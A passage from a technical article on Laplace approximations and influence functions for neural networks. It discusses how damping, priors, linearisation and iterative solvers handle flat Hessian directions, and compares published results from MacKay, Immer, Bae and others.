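With little damping, the two methods agree. With damping of 1, the sandwich variance in the flat direction is a hundredth of the Laplace variance. It also exactly equals the sandwich variance in the steep direction, so a user who saw only the sandwich variances could not tell which direction the data constrain ten thousand times more tightly.

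As $s$ falls from a large value, the resampling variance $s/(s+\lambda)^2$ and the Laplace variance both rise at first. The resampling variance peaks at $1/(4\lambda)$ when $s=\lambda$, then falls to zero as $s$ does, while the Laplace variance keeps rising to the prior variance, $1/\lambda$. When a direction's curvature $s$ is much smaller than the damping $\lambda$, the Laplace variance is therefore close to that of the prior, and the resampling estimate shows almost no uncertainty.

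A standard decomposition identifies what goes missing. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, the fit is ridge regression, or least squares with weight decay. It shrinks each coordinate towards zero by the factor $s/(s+\lambda)$, so a true coordinate of $\theta$ leaves an error of $\lambda\theta/(s+\lambda)$ even before noise comes in. This error is the bias of the fit. If $\theta$ has the variance $1/\lambda$ that the prior assigns to it, the average squared bias is $\lambda/(s+\lambda)^2$, and

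$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{s+\lambda}}_{\text{Laplace variance}}=\underbrace{\frac{s}{(s+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{sandwich variance}}+\underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{(s+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{average squared bias}}.$$

For the flat direction at $\lambda=1$, this comes to $0.99=0.0098+0.98$. Refitting on new samples gives almost the same value each time because the penalty holds the fits close to zero, but they may all be wrong. The Laplace variance includes this possible error, assuming the prior is right about its size, while the sandwich variance omits it.

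The same thing happens in a neural network, because the training gradients have only small components along flat directions. For squared error and a single output, the curvature of the GGN along $u_j$ is $s_j = \sum_i(u_j^{\top}\nabla f(x_i))^2$, and the loss gradient of example $i$ along $u_j$ is its error times $u_j^{\top}\nabla f(x_i)$. The middle factor of the sandwich along $u_j$ is therefore at most $s_j$ times the largest squared error. If $s_j$ is exactly zero, every training example has zero gradient along $u_j$, so its influence along $u_j$ is zero for any positive damping. This is also true for softmax classifiers.

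The overall training gradient also tends to be small along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Garrod and Keating prove that in their simplified network the gradient of the data loss occupies only as many dimensions as there are classes, all within the span of the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Earlier experiments had found the same tendency in real classifiers. In the language model, Meterez and colleagues found that, after rescaling for Adam, the squared component of the gradient along an eigenvector shrank slightly faster than the GGN eigenvalue over the part of the tail they could resolve. Because the gradients of individual examples may cancel in the overall gradient, these results don't rule out large individual gradients along these eigenvectors, but the bound above does.

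In a classifier that has fitted all its training labels, the sandwich variance is smaller still. An example with probability $p$ on its correct label contributes $p(1-p)$ times the squared gradient of its score to the curvature, but only $(1-p)^2$ times the same squared gradient to the middle factor. At $p=0.999$, the contribution to the middle factor is about a thousand times smaller. If the probabilities were accurate, about one label in a thousand would differ from the network's prediction, and those examples would add enough to the middle factor to make it match the curvature, but there are no such examples in the training set when the network has fitted every label.

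A small sandwich variance in a flat direction may be correctly calculated. If no training example has a gradient along a direction, resampling the examples cannot move the parameters along it, so every refit of a linear model from the same starting point would keep its initial value there. A different random start would give a different value. The resampling formula misses this variation, which arises because the data do not determine the parameters in that direction, because it holds the starting point fixed.

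Without damping, errors in the curvature enter the sandwich variance squared. If the middle factor is computed correctly from the gradients, misestimating an eigenvalue of 0.01 as 0.001 raises the sandwich variance from 100 to 10,000, while the Laplace variance rises only to 1,000. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) write in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* that Laplace approximations and influence-based methods both break down under underdetermination. They do, but with damping, which nearly everyone adds, they break down in opposite ways. The Laplace variance comes to depend on the prior, while the sandwich variance goes to zero.

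### A nuisance, a signal or a failed approximation

Researchers disagree about what a near-zero eigenvalue means, and their remedies follow from their answers.

Many practitioners treat ill-conditioning as a numerical nuisance. Because the curvature is too small to measure reliably, they add damping or a prior, replace the Hessian with the GGN, and check that the results are useful. The example supports this approach, since a tenfold error in the curvature changes the Laplace variance by only 1% when $\lambda=1$. But $\lambda$ then determines the result in every flat direction, so practitioners have to justify its value.

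Madras and colleagues object that ill-conditioning is more than a numerical problem and call it "a clear signal of extrapolation". If a prediction depends on a direction that the data do not constrain, the prediction is unreliable, and damping that direction away removes the evidence of this. Their local ensembles method therefore scores a prediction by the component of its gradient in the flat directions, without inverting the Hessian. They are right about the two-parameter example, where the model is linear, the quadratic approximation is exact, and the data leave the flat coordinate with a standard deviation of 10. The confident classifier is a harder case for their argument because its curvature is small even though the labels constrain the outputs well.

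The more radical view is that a near-zero eigenvalue means the quadratic approximation itself has failed. For example, a loss that grows as the fourth power of the distance from its minimum has zero second derivative there but still confines the parameter. In a singular model, where different parameters can give the same predictions and the Fisher matrix is not invertible at some parameter values, the posterior may not resemble a Gaussian however much data there is. On this view, neither damping the eigenvalue nor treating its direction as free solves the problem, because both assume the second derivative describes the loss adequately.

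Meterez and colleagues provide some evidence against the broadest version of that claim. They replaced their language model's loss with a quadratic built from the gradient and the GGN at a checkpoint, continued training on the quadratic for up to a tenth of the length of the original run, and then tested the resulting parameters in the real network. When they started 90% of the way through training, the quadratic predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for most or all of the continued training. When they started halfway through, it was that accurate for at most a fifth of the continued training.

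Late in training, then, the quadratic can describe the loss well along the optimiser's path. This is encouraging for influence functions, which concern small changes to the trained parameters, but less so for the Laplace approximation. Its Gaussian extends furthest in the directions where the gradient is weakest, and the optimiser tends to move least in those directions.

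## First view: a prior and a linearised network make the Laplace approximation usable

For a Bayesian, a Gaussian that is very wide in a flat direction can be correct. If the data carry no information about a direction in parameter space, the posterior there should equal the prior. In the Laplace approximation, the variance in a direction approaches the prior variance $1/\lambda$ as the curvature of the loss goes to zero. The variance in a flat direction is infinite only if $\lambda=0$, which assumes that a weight of a billion was as plausible before training as a weight of one.

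MacKay argued along these lines in *Bayesian interpolation* (1992), where he fitted a curve to noisy points. Least squares alone is ill-posed for this task, because many curves may fit equally well, or the best one may swing wildly to follow the noise. MacKay considered the model incomplete without a prior. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) proved that when a linear regression has $n$ observations and $d>n$ parameters, the prior alone sets the variance in $d-n$ directions.

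### How many parameters the data determine

MacKay also gave a way to count the directions in which the data outweigh the prior. Crediting Stephen Gull, he defined the effective number of parameters,

$$\gamma=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}=d-\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its curvature is far above $\lambda$ and nearly 0 if it is far below. For the two-parameter model with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, the count depends on $\lambda$ as follows.

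| Prior precision $\lambda$ | Steep direction | Flat direction | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

Each entry is also the share of the prior variance that the data remove. At $\lambda=1$, the data remove 99% of it in the steep direction and 1% in the flat direction.

The same number limits how uncertain a linear model can be about its own training inputs. With squared loss and noise of variance 1, $H$ is the sum of the outer products $g_ig_i^{\top}$ of the prediction gradients, so the Laplace variances at the training inputs add up to

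$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i^{\top}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i=\mathrm{tr}\left[H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\right]=\gamma.$$

At $\lambda=1$, that is 0.25 for each of the four training inputs in the example. A model that is linear in its parameters keeps its fit to the training data however wide the Gaussian is in flat directions. MacKay also used $\gamma$ to correct the noise estimate. Each well-determined parameter fits about one data point's worth of noise, so he divided the sum of squared errors by $n-\gamma$, much as a statistician divides by $n-1$ after fitting a mean.

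Maddox and colleagues computed $\gamma$ for image classifiers of increasing width. Once the networks were wide enough to fit their training data, the wider ones had fewer effective parameters and lower test loss. They computed only the largest eigenvalues, reasoning that the small ones add little. This may be wrong when the eigenvalues have a long tail. Suppose that 150 million eigenvalues fall off as $1/i$, roughly like those of the language model that Meterez and colleagues measured, and that the first 100,000 exceed $\lambda$. Then $\gamma$ is about 730,000, and most of it comes from directions with curvature below $\lambda$, because there are so many of them, even though the data determine each one only slightly.

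### Why sampled networks fit badly

The most direct way to use the Gaussian is to draw parameter vectors from it, run the network with each, and average the predictions. For neural networks this often works badly, because many of the sampled networks don't even fit the training data. Neil Lawrence described this problem, known as underfitting, in 2001.

The ReLU unit from the previous section, with output $abx$ for a positive input $x$, shows how it happens. If training ends at $a=b=1$, every other positive pair with $ab=1$ computes the same function, and these pairs form a curved valley in the loss. The Gaussian spreads along the straight line tangent to the valley at the trained point. Moving along this line to $(1+t,1-t)$ leaves the valley and shrinks the output to $(1-t^2)x$. With $\lambda=1$, a step of one standard deviation ($t=1/\sqrt2$) halves the output. More data makes this worse,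 because the Gaussian stays just as wide along the line while the loss rises more steeply on either side of the valley.

In a large network, such errors accumulate over millions of directions. Along every direction of zero curvature, a sample is the trained value plus a random draw from the prior. If most directions have zero curvature, the sampled weights are about as noisy as those of an untrained network drawn from the prior.

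Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. They kept the number of parameters fixed and added training data, which raised the rank of the GGN and so left fewer directions with zero curvature. Underfitting became less severe, as the explanation predicts.

Sampling can also fail without a valley of equivalent parameters. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, give an example in which the two-parameter function $5\tanh(wx+b)$ has to assign negative inputs to one class and positive inputs to the other. Only positive slopes $w$ are compatible with the data, so the true posterior is skewed, but the Laplace approximation is a symmetric Gaussian that extends to negative slopes. A sample with a negative slope swaps the two classes.

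### Predicting with the linearised network

Immer and colleagues kept the Gaussian but made predictions with the linearised network. They point out that the GGN is the exact Hessian of the linearised network, so replacing $H$ with the GGN already changes the model, and the resulting Gaussian describes the linearised network's parameters. Predicting with the linearised network is therefore consistent, whereas running the original network with samples from this Gaussian mixes two models.

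For the ReLU unit, the linearised output is $(a+b-1)x$, which stays the same when $a$ rises and $b$ falls by equal amounts. More generally, a step in any direction where all the training gradients are zero leaves the linearised outputs on the training data unchanged. The linearised network is linear only in its parameters, so it can still be nonlinear in its input $x$.

Immer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a convolutional network and a K-FAC approximation of the GGN. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, which penalises low probabilities for the correct labels, and the calibration error, the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy. The last column gives the AUROC for distinguishing the test photographs from pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. This is the probability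 that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty score than a random test photograph, and 0.5 is chance.

| Prediction method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.79 |
| Sampled weights | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.69 |
| Sampled weights, narrowed Gaussian | 80.8% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.78 |
| Linearised network | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.84 |

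Linearisation raised the accuracy from 22% to 81%. But compared with the trained network alone, the linearised approximation mainly improved the detection of house numbers, and its calibration was slightly worse.

The narrowed Gaussian comes from a 2018 method by Hippolyt Ritter and colleagues, who added damping to each of the two Kronecker factors separately. Multiplying the damped factors adds extra positive terms to the precision, so the Gaussian shrinks. Immer and colleagues call this an ad hoc approximation that can distort the posterior. In their test, it restored the accuracy, but detection was no better than with the trained network alone.

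On each of eight small classification data sets, the linearised network had a lower negative log-likelihood than sampled weights, but it didn't always beat the trained network. On handwritten digits, the scores were 0.875 for sampled weights, 0.250 for the linearised network and 0.094 for the trained network alone. Refitting the Gaussian within the linearised model lowered its score from 0.250 to 0.150, so a poor Gaussian was part of the problem, but some underfitting remained.

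Daxberger and colleagues then compared many variants to find a good default for their software. They recommend treating only the last layer as uncertain, since applying the Laplace approximation to all the weights of a trained network usually underfits more and takes more computation. This default lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on images from other data sets from 76% to 69%, and a variant with the full empirical Fisher for the last layer lowered it to 56%. But the classifier became only slightly better at telling these images from CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC rose from 92.1% to 92.2% with the default and 92.4% with the variant, while an ensemble of separately trained networks reached 94.0%.

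The results were more favourable on five data sets where the training and test data differ in realistic ways, such as tissue slides from different hospitals. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the trained network on these data sets, and about as good as an ensemble or temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one number fitted on validation data.

The strongest practical argument for the default is its speed. Daxberger and colleagues found that it took almost no longer than an ordinary network, while ensembles and two other Bayesian methods took two to five times as long. Developers are still building tools for this approach, including *laplax* (2025), a library for the JAX framework.

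### Setting the prior precision

Practitioners choose $\lambda$ either by testing several values on validation data or by maximising the marginal likelihood. In the Laplace approximation, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

$$\log p(D\mid\lambda)\approx -L(\hat\theta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat\theta\|^2-\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log\left(1+\frac{s_j}{\lambda}\right).$$

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises weights that are large for the assumed prior. The sum at the end penalises a prior so wide that the data rule out most of it. A direction with $s_j=0$ adds $\log 1=0$ to this sum, so undetermined parameters carry no penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero, with the curvature held fixed, gives MacKay's condition

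$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma}{\|\hat\theta\|^2}.$$

The prior variance $1/\lambda$ is therefore the sum of the squared weights divided by the effective number of parameters.

MacKay compared this method with validation by fitting a curve with 60 basis functions to 37 data points. The marginal likelihood peaked at a precision of 2.5, with error bars from 1.3 to 5.0. He also measured the error on two test sets, each more than twice as large as the training set. The minima of the two test errors were harder to locate and further apart.

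To choose the prior precision $\lambda$ for neural networks, Immer and colleagues used validation data, while Daxberger and colleagues use the marginal likelihood by default. Some researchers also tune $\lambda$ with examples from outside the training distribution. The choice strongly affects sampled weights. Roy and colleagues note that a high prior precision reduces underfitting but also shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero. Linearised predictions are less sensitive to $\lambda$. On a small two-class problem, Bergamin and colleagues found that skipping the tuning raised the negative log-likelihood of these predictions from 0.325 to 0.403 and left their accuracy at 87%.

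### The objection to tuning the prior after training

A prior is supposed to describe what was plausible before seeing the data, so choosing it afterwards looks like cheating. Bergamin and colleagues call the practice "not theoretically justified", although they use it themselves. Changing $\lambda$ after training also moves the peak of the posterior, but the Gaussian stays centred on the weights trained with the old $\lambda$.

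MacKay had the same worry about the timing when he first met the method. He answered that a Bayesian who doesn't know $\lambda$ should put a prior on it too, then average over all its values, weighted by how well each explains the data. If one value has most of the weight, using it alone gives nearly the same result. He estimated the standard deviation of $\log\lambda$ as $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$. With $\gamma=1{,}000$ effective parameters, $\lambda$ is uncertain by about 4.5%, so using a single value is harmless. With one effective parameter, as in the two-parameter example at $\lambda=1$, $\lambda$ is uncertain by a factor of four in either direction.

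MacKay's estimate assumes that only a few eigenvalues lie within a factor of $e\approx2.7$ of $\lambda$. In the long-tailed spectrum described above, about 235,000 do, so the formula is unreliable there. The peak is probably still narrow, because so many directions contribute.

Using one $\lambda$ for every direction is harder to justify. Suppose least squares, with no prior, sets both coordinates of the two-parameter model to 1. MacKay's condition then gives $\lambda\approx1.02$ and a variance of 0.97 in the flat direction. If the steep coordinate is 3 instead, $\lambda$ drops to about 0.12 and the variance in the flat direction rises to 7.7, even though the data about that direction haven't changed. The flat direction's variance depends on the steep coordinate only because the prior assumes that both coordinates come from the same distribution.

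Early evidence showed that this assumption can fail. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay compared the marginal likelihoods of about a hundred small networks with their test errors. The two agreed very well when different groups of weights had their own decay rates, but much less well when all the weights shared one rate. A separate $\lambda$ for each layer or group is therefore a natural improvement, but the well-determined weights within a group still set the variance of the undetermined ones.

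Defenders of the Laplace approximation can reply that the data don't determine the variance in a flat direction, so any finite value has to rest on an assumption. Damping chosen for numerical convenience is also an assumption, and a prior at least makes it explicit. MacKay argued similarly that subjective priors in general are also present in other methods, but left unstated.

This is a good argument for having a prior, but it doesn't show that the tuned value is right. David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that the two tuning methods can give very different results. He applied last-layer linearised Laplace to five classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. With $\lambda$ set by marginal likelihood, the average calibration error rose from 0.096 to 0.368. At 74% accuracy, overconfidence alone can produce an error of at most 0.26, so the classifiers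 must have been underconfident on many images. When David chose $\lambda$ on validation data instead, he got 10,000, which made the Gaussian so narrow that the predictions were effectively those of the trained network.

Yet the badly calibrated version was the best at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.85 for the trained network and 0.86 for an ensemble. The best choice of $\lambda$ therefore depends on whether the goal is accurate probabilities or detecting unfamiliar inputs. It would not depend on the goal if $\lambda$ described which weights were plausible before training.

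### Following the curved valley

Linearisation avoids the valley walls by leaving them out of the model. Several researchers have instead tried to keep the original network and bend the samples to follow the valley.

Bergamin and colleagues treat the loss as the height of a landscape over parameter space and measure distances along its surface. A small step $v$ then has squared length $\|v\|^2+(v^{\top}\nabla L)^2$, where $L$ here includes the weight-decay penalty. Their Riemannian Laplace approximation draws a vector from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian and uses it as the starting velocity of a geodesic, the straightest possible path on the surface. The sample is the point that the path reaches after one unit of time. If $c(t)$ is the position at time $t$, the path satisfies

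$$\ddot c=-\frac{\dot c^{\top}H(c)\,\dot c}{1+\|\nabla L(c)\|^2}\,\nabla L(c).$$

Where the loss curves upward along the direction of travel, the acceleration points toward lower loss, so a path that starts to climb turns back.

In a test with 5,000 training images of handwritten digits, ordinary sampling reached 88.7% accuracy, linearised Laplace 94.9% and the Riemannian version 96.7%, compared with 95.0% for the trained network alone. On the small two-class problem, the Riemannian version's negative log-likelihood was almost the same with a tuned prior (0.287) as with an untuned one (0.285). Bergamin and colleagues conclude that their method needs neither linearisation nor a carefully tuned prior. But their regression experiment suggests that when the Hessian is extremely degenerate, the starting velocities are huge and the method performs poorly too.

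The main drawback is the computation needed to solve a differential equation for every sample. Each evaluation requires a gradient and a Hessian-vector product over the training data, and larger networks need more solver steps. Bergamin and colleagues therefore kept their image classifier small. Using random batches of 1,000 images reduced the computation per step but lowered the accuracy on digits to 95.7%.

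Roy and colleagues study a related defect, that the uncertainty depends on how the parameters represent a function. The ReLU unit computes the same function with $a=b=1$ as with $a=0.1$ and $b=10$. With one training example at $x=1$ and $\lambda=10$, however, the linearised Laplace variance of its output at that point is 0.17 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. Weight decay favours the balanced weights, but training may stop before it reaches them. A reparameterisation-invariant method would give the same answer for both. Roy and colleagues prove that linearised Laplace is invariant only to infinitesimally small changes of the parameters, and they see this limited invariance as the reason it underfits less than ordinary sampling.

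Their alternative, Laplace diffusion, replaces one large random step with many small ones. After each step, it recomputes the GGN at the new parameters and uses it to scale the next step, moving only in directions that change the network's outputs on the training data. On handwritten digits, with a network of 44,000 parameters, it reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for linearised Laplace and 14.6% for ordinary sampling. Its AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing was 0.91, against 0.76 for linearised Laplace. For telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, the scores were much closer, at 0.862 and 0.854. All the methods used the same prior precision, so linearised Laplace may have done worse than it would have with a value tuned for it.

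Laplace diffusion drops the requirement that the posterior should return to the prior where data are lacking. In the previous section's example of a straight line with one data point at $x=\tfrac13$, if the noise has variance 1, the direction that the data point determines contributes a variance of 15 to the prediction at $x=10$. With $\lambda=1$, the undetermined direction would add 84, but Laplace diffusion never moves along it. Roy and colleagues also describe a diffusion that moves only through parameters with identical training predictions, which is closer to the view that the uncertainty lies in the flat directions.

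Sampling by diffusion takes a constant factor longer than ordinary Laplace sampling. It also needs the full GGN, at least through matrix-vector products, because diagonal and layer-by-layer approximations destroy the invariance. The largest network in the main tests had 270,000 parameters.

To handle larger networks, David followed the valley only roughly. His method, tubular low-rank Laplace, finds 30 steep directions at the trained parameters. It then builds a path of 40 points, starting in a random direction perpendicular to the steep ones, using the gradient to correct each step and slightly adjusting the steep directions along the way. To draw a sample, it picks one of these points at random and adds Gaussian noise in the steep directions there. The user sets the overall amount of noise using validation data, so a tuned constant again determines how uncertain the predictions are.

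On CIFAR-100, averaging 25 such samples reduced the calibration error from 0.096 to 0.013, compared with 0.028 for temperature scaling. The negative log-likelihood fell from 1.040 to 0.951, but temperature scaling alone reduced it to 0.960 and an ensemble to 0.805. Each sample requires its own run of the network and, if the network uses batch normalisation, recalculating its internal averages on training data. Recomputing the steep directions along the path would have added about 90 minutes per network and hardly changed the predictions.

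David's controls suggest that following the valley contributed little. Adding noise only around the trained parameters gave almost the same scores as adding it along the whole path. Replacing the steep directions with random ones made the calibration error worse but slightly improved the negative log-likelihood. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, noise around the trained parameters improved calibration in all ten test splits, but temperature scaling, which fits a single number, did better on both measures.

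## Second half of the first view: damping gives influence functions an answerable question

In the Laplace approximation, the constant $\lambda$ comes from a prior. Influence functions have no prior, and Koh and Liang added $\lambda$ to the eigenvalues only to make the Hessian positive definite. With damping, and with the GGN (written $G$ below) in place of the Hessian, the estimated effect of deleting example $i$ is

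$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The best defence of damping is that this formula approximates a definite change to the trained network, though a more local one than retraining would make. The size of that change depends on $\lambda$ and on when the user stops the computation, because stopping early has nearly the same effect as raising $\lambda$.

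Most papers on influence functions average the loss over the $n$ training examples instead of summing it. A damping of 0.001 for the average over 6,000 examples is equivalent to a damping of 6 for the sum. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) warns that published damping values can differ by a factor of $n$ for this reason alone.

### Iterative solvers

For a test prediction with gradient $g$, the user needs the vector $v=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g$. Conjugate gradients would find it exactly after $d$ steps, but with millions of parameters, users stop far sooner. Each step also requires a pass through the whole training set, because the method fails if the matrix changes between steps.

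LiSSA, short for linear time stochastic second-order algorithm, can use a small random batch at each step instead. Starting from $v_0=0$, it repeats

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+\eta\left[g-(G+\lambda I)v_t\right].$$

This is gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on the quadratic that $v$ minimises. When $v_t$ stops changing, the bracket is zero and $v_t$ is the answer. The method converges only if $\eta$ times the largest eigenvalue is below 2. The random batches make the result noisy. Bae and colleagues ran 5,000 or 10,000 steps, averaged five runs, and tuned the step size separately.

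Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues found that the software had used different damping for the two algorithms, and that this explained the difference in accuracy.

### Stopping early adds damping

To see what happens when LiSSA stops early, take $\lambda=0$ and a direction of curvature $s$. Each step multiplies the remaining error in that direction by $1-\eta s$. After $T$ steps, the algorithm has multiplied the component of $g$ by

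$$\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta s)^t=\frac{1-(1-\eta s)^T}{s}$$

instead of by $1/s$. If $s$ is large, the power vanishes and the factor is $1/s$, as it should be. If $s$ is close to zero, $(1-\eta s)^T$ is about $1-\eta Ts$, so the factor is about $\eta T$. Stopping after $T$ steps therefore limits the factor to $\eta T$, much as damping limits it to $1/\lambda$. The table compares the two for $\eta=0.01$ and $T=1{,}000$, which corresponds to $\lambda=1/(\eta T)=0.1$.

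| Curvature $s$ | Exact inverse | LiSSA after 1,000 steps | Damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

In the two-parameter model with curvatures 100 and 0.01, the step size has to stay below 0.02 or the steep direction diverges. At 0.01, the steep direction converges in a single step, while the flat direction needs about 30,000 steps to come within 5% of the correct value. Because of this ill-conditioning, the user has to either take many steps or accept the extra damping.

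According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), when the series already includes damping, stopping after $T$ steps raises the effective damping from $\lambda$ to about $\lambda+1/(\eta T)$. A user who sets $\lambda=0.001$ and stops at $\eta T=10$ therefore gets an effective damping of about 0.1, a hundred times the value they set. Running more steps reduces the added damping but doesn't remove $\lambda$ itself. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) points out that a large $\lambda$ makes the computation more stable but moves its target away from the true inverse.

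### EK-FAC

LiSSA has to start again for every test prediction, while EK-FAC does most of its computation once per network. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

EK-FAC starts from K-FAC's two matrices for each layer, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Let the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ be their eigenvectors. Each pair of an output eigenvector and an input eigenvector defines a direction in the layer's parameter space. Plain K-FAC takes the product of the two eigenvalues as the curvature in that direction. EK-FAC instead measures the average squared gradient along it and stores the results in a table $\Lambda$. To apply the damped inverse to a vector, the user arranges its entries in a matrix $V$ of the same shape as the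 layer and computes

$$Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^{\top}VQ_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^{\top},$$

dividing entry by entry. Damping adds $\lambda$ to each entry of $\Lambda$ before the division. For a square layer, EK-FAC stores about three times as many numbers as the layer has weights. Like K-FAC, it ignores interactions between layers.

Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ in each layer to a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue, which avoids the confusion over factors of $n$. How strongly this damps the inverse depends on the spectrum. If the $i$-th largest of a layer's 10 million eigenvalues were proportional to $1/i$, about 40% of them would be smaller than $\lambda$. If 98% of them were zero, as in Papyan's image classifier, nearly all of them would be smaller than $\lambda$.

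### The proximal Bregman response function

Since networks violate the assumptions behind influence functions, Bae and colleagues looked for a quantity that damped estimates do approximate. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It describes how the parameters change when someone reduces the weight of one example while penalising changes to the network's other predictions and to its parameters. To reduce the weight of example $i$ by $\varepsilon$, minimise

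$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}D_k\big(f(x_k,\theta),f(x_k,\hat\theta)\big)-\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2.$$

The PBRF is the minimising $\theta$ as a function of $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon=1$ corresponds to deletion. Here $D_k$ is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss exceeds its tangent at the trained output $\hat y=f(x_k,\hat\theta)$. With $\ell_k$ written as a function of the output $y$, it is

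$$D_k(y,\hat y)=\ell_k(y)-\ell_k(\hat y)-\nabla\ell_k(\hat y)^{\top}(y-\hat y).$$

For half the squared error, $D_k$ is $\tfrac12(y-\hat y)^2$, which does not depend on the true label. For cross-entropy, minimising $D_k$ is equivalent to training on the network's own probabilities instead of the labels.

If the loss is convex in the outputs, $D_k$ is never negative, and it is zero when the output hasn't changed. The trained parameters $\hat\theta$ therefore minimise the new objective at $\varepsilon=0$, even if training stopped early. With $\lambda>0$ they are also the only minimiser, even if the original loss has many flat directions.

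The damped influence formula follows from a second-order expansion. Let $\delta=\theta-\hat\theta$. Both $D_k$ and its gradient with respect to the outputs are zero at $\hat\theta$, so the part of the Hessian that the GGN normally drops, the curvature of the network weighted by that gradient, is zero too. What remains is $D_k\approx\tfrac12\delta^{\top}J_k^{\top}\Lambda_kJ_k\delta$, where $\Lambda_k$ is again the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. Summing over the examples gives $G$, and replacing $\ell_i$ with its linear approximation turns the objective into

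$$\tfrac12\delta^{\top}G\delta-\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta=\varepsilon(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$, which at $\varepsilon=1$ is the damped estimate. For this objective, the GGN is the exact Hessian at $\hat\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving the parameters.

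The two-parameter model shows how far this can be from retraining. The table gives the size of the shift caused by deleting one of the four training examples with errors of size 1, with $\lambda=1$ in the damped rows.

| Calculation | Shift in steep coordinate | Shift in flat coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Influence without damping | 0.05 | 5 |
| Influence with damping | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| PBRF | 0.07 | 0.07 |
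| Retraining to convergence | 0.10 | 10 |

The damped estimate is a quarter below the PBRF, but retraining moves the flat coordinate 200 times as far. Gradient descent would need tens of thousands of steps to move it that far, and few people train that long to account for one missing example. Bae and colleagues therefore suggest interpreting the damped estimate as the response to limited further training from the current parameters.

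### Where the gap to retraining comes from

To measure each departure from retraining, Bae and colleagues trained a range of networks and repeatedly removed one randomly chosen training example, 20 times per network. Each time, they began with retraining from the original random start and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate:

1. They started from the trained parameters instead of the random start.
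2. They added the damping penalty.
3. They replaced the training loss with the Bregman divergence, so that further training could not lower the loss on the other examples.
4. They linearised the network and made the loss quadratic.
5. They solved the resulting equations approximately with LiSSA.

The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data before and after each change.

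| Network and data | Start | Damping | Unfinished training | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two hidden layers, handwritten digits | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two hidden layers, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
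| Small transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training account for almost all of the gap between influence estimates and retraining. The PBRF differs from retraining in these three respects, and from the influence estimate only through linearisation and the solver. For the digit classifier with two hidden layers, influence estimates of the change in test loss had a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF, 0.22 with retraining from the trained parameters and −0.55 with retraining from scratch. For ResNet-20, the corresponding correlations were 0.81, 0.02 and 0.09.

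Bae and colleagues argue that unfinished training is a nuisance because further training changes the network whether or not an example is removed. They tested this by continuing training twice, once with the example and once without it, and taking the difference. The correlation with influence estimates (here computed with the full Hessian) rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on the digits and from 0.05 to 0.69 on the clothing images. This is good evidence for their argument because the comparison uses ordinary training rather than the PBRF.

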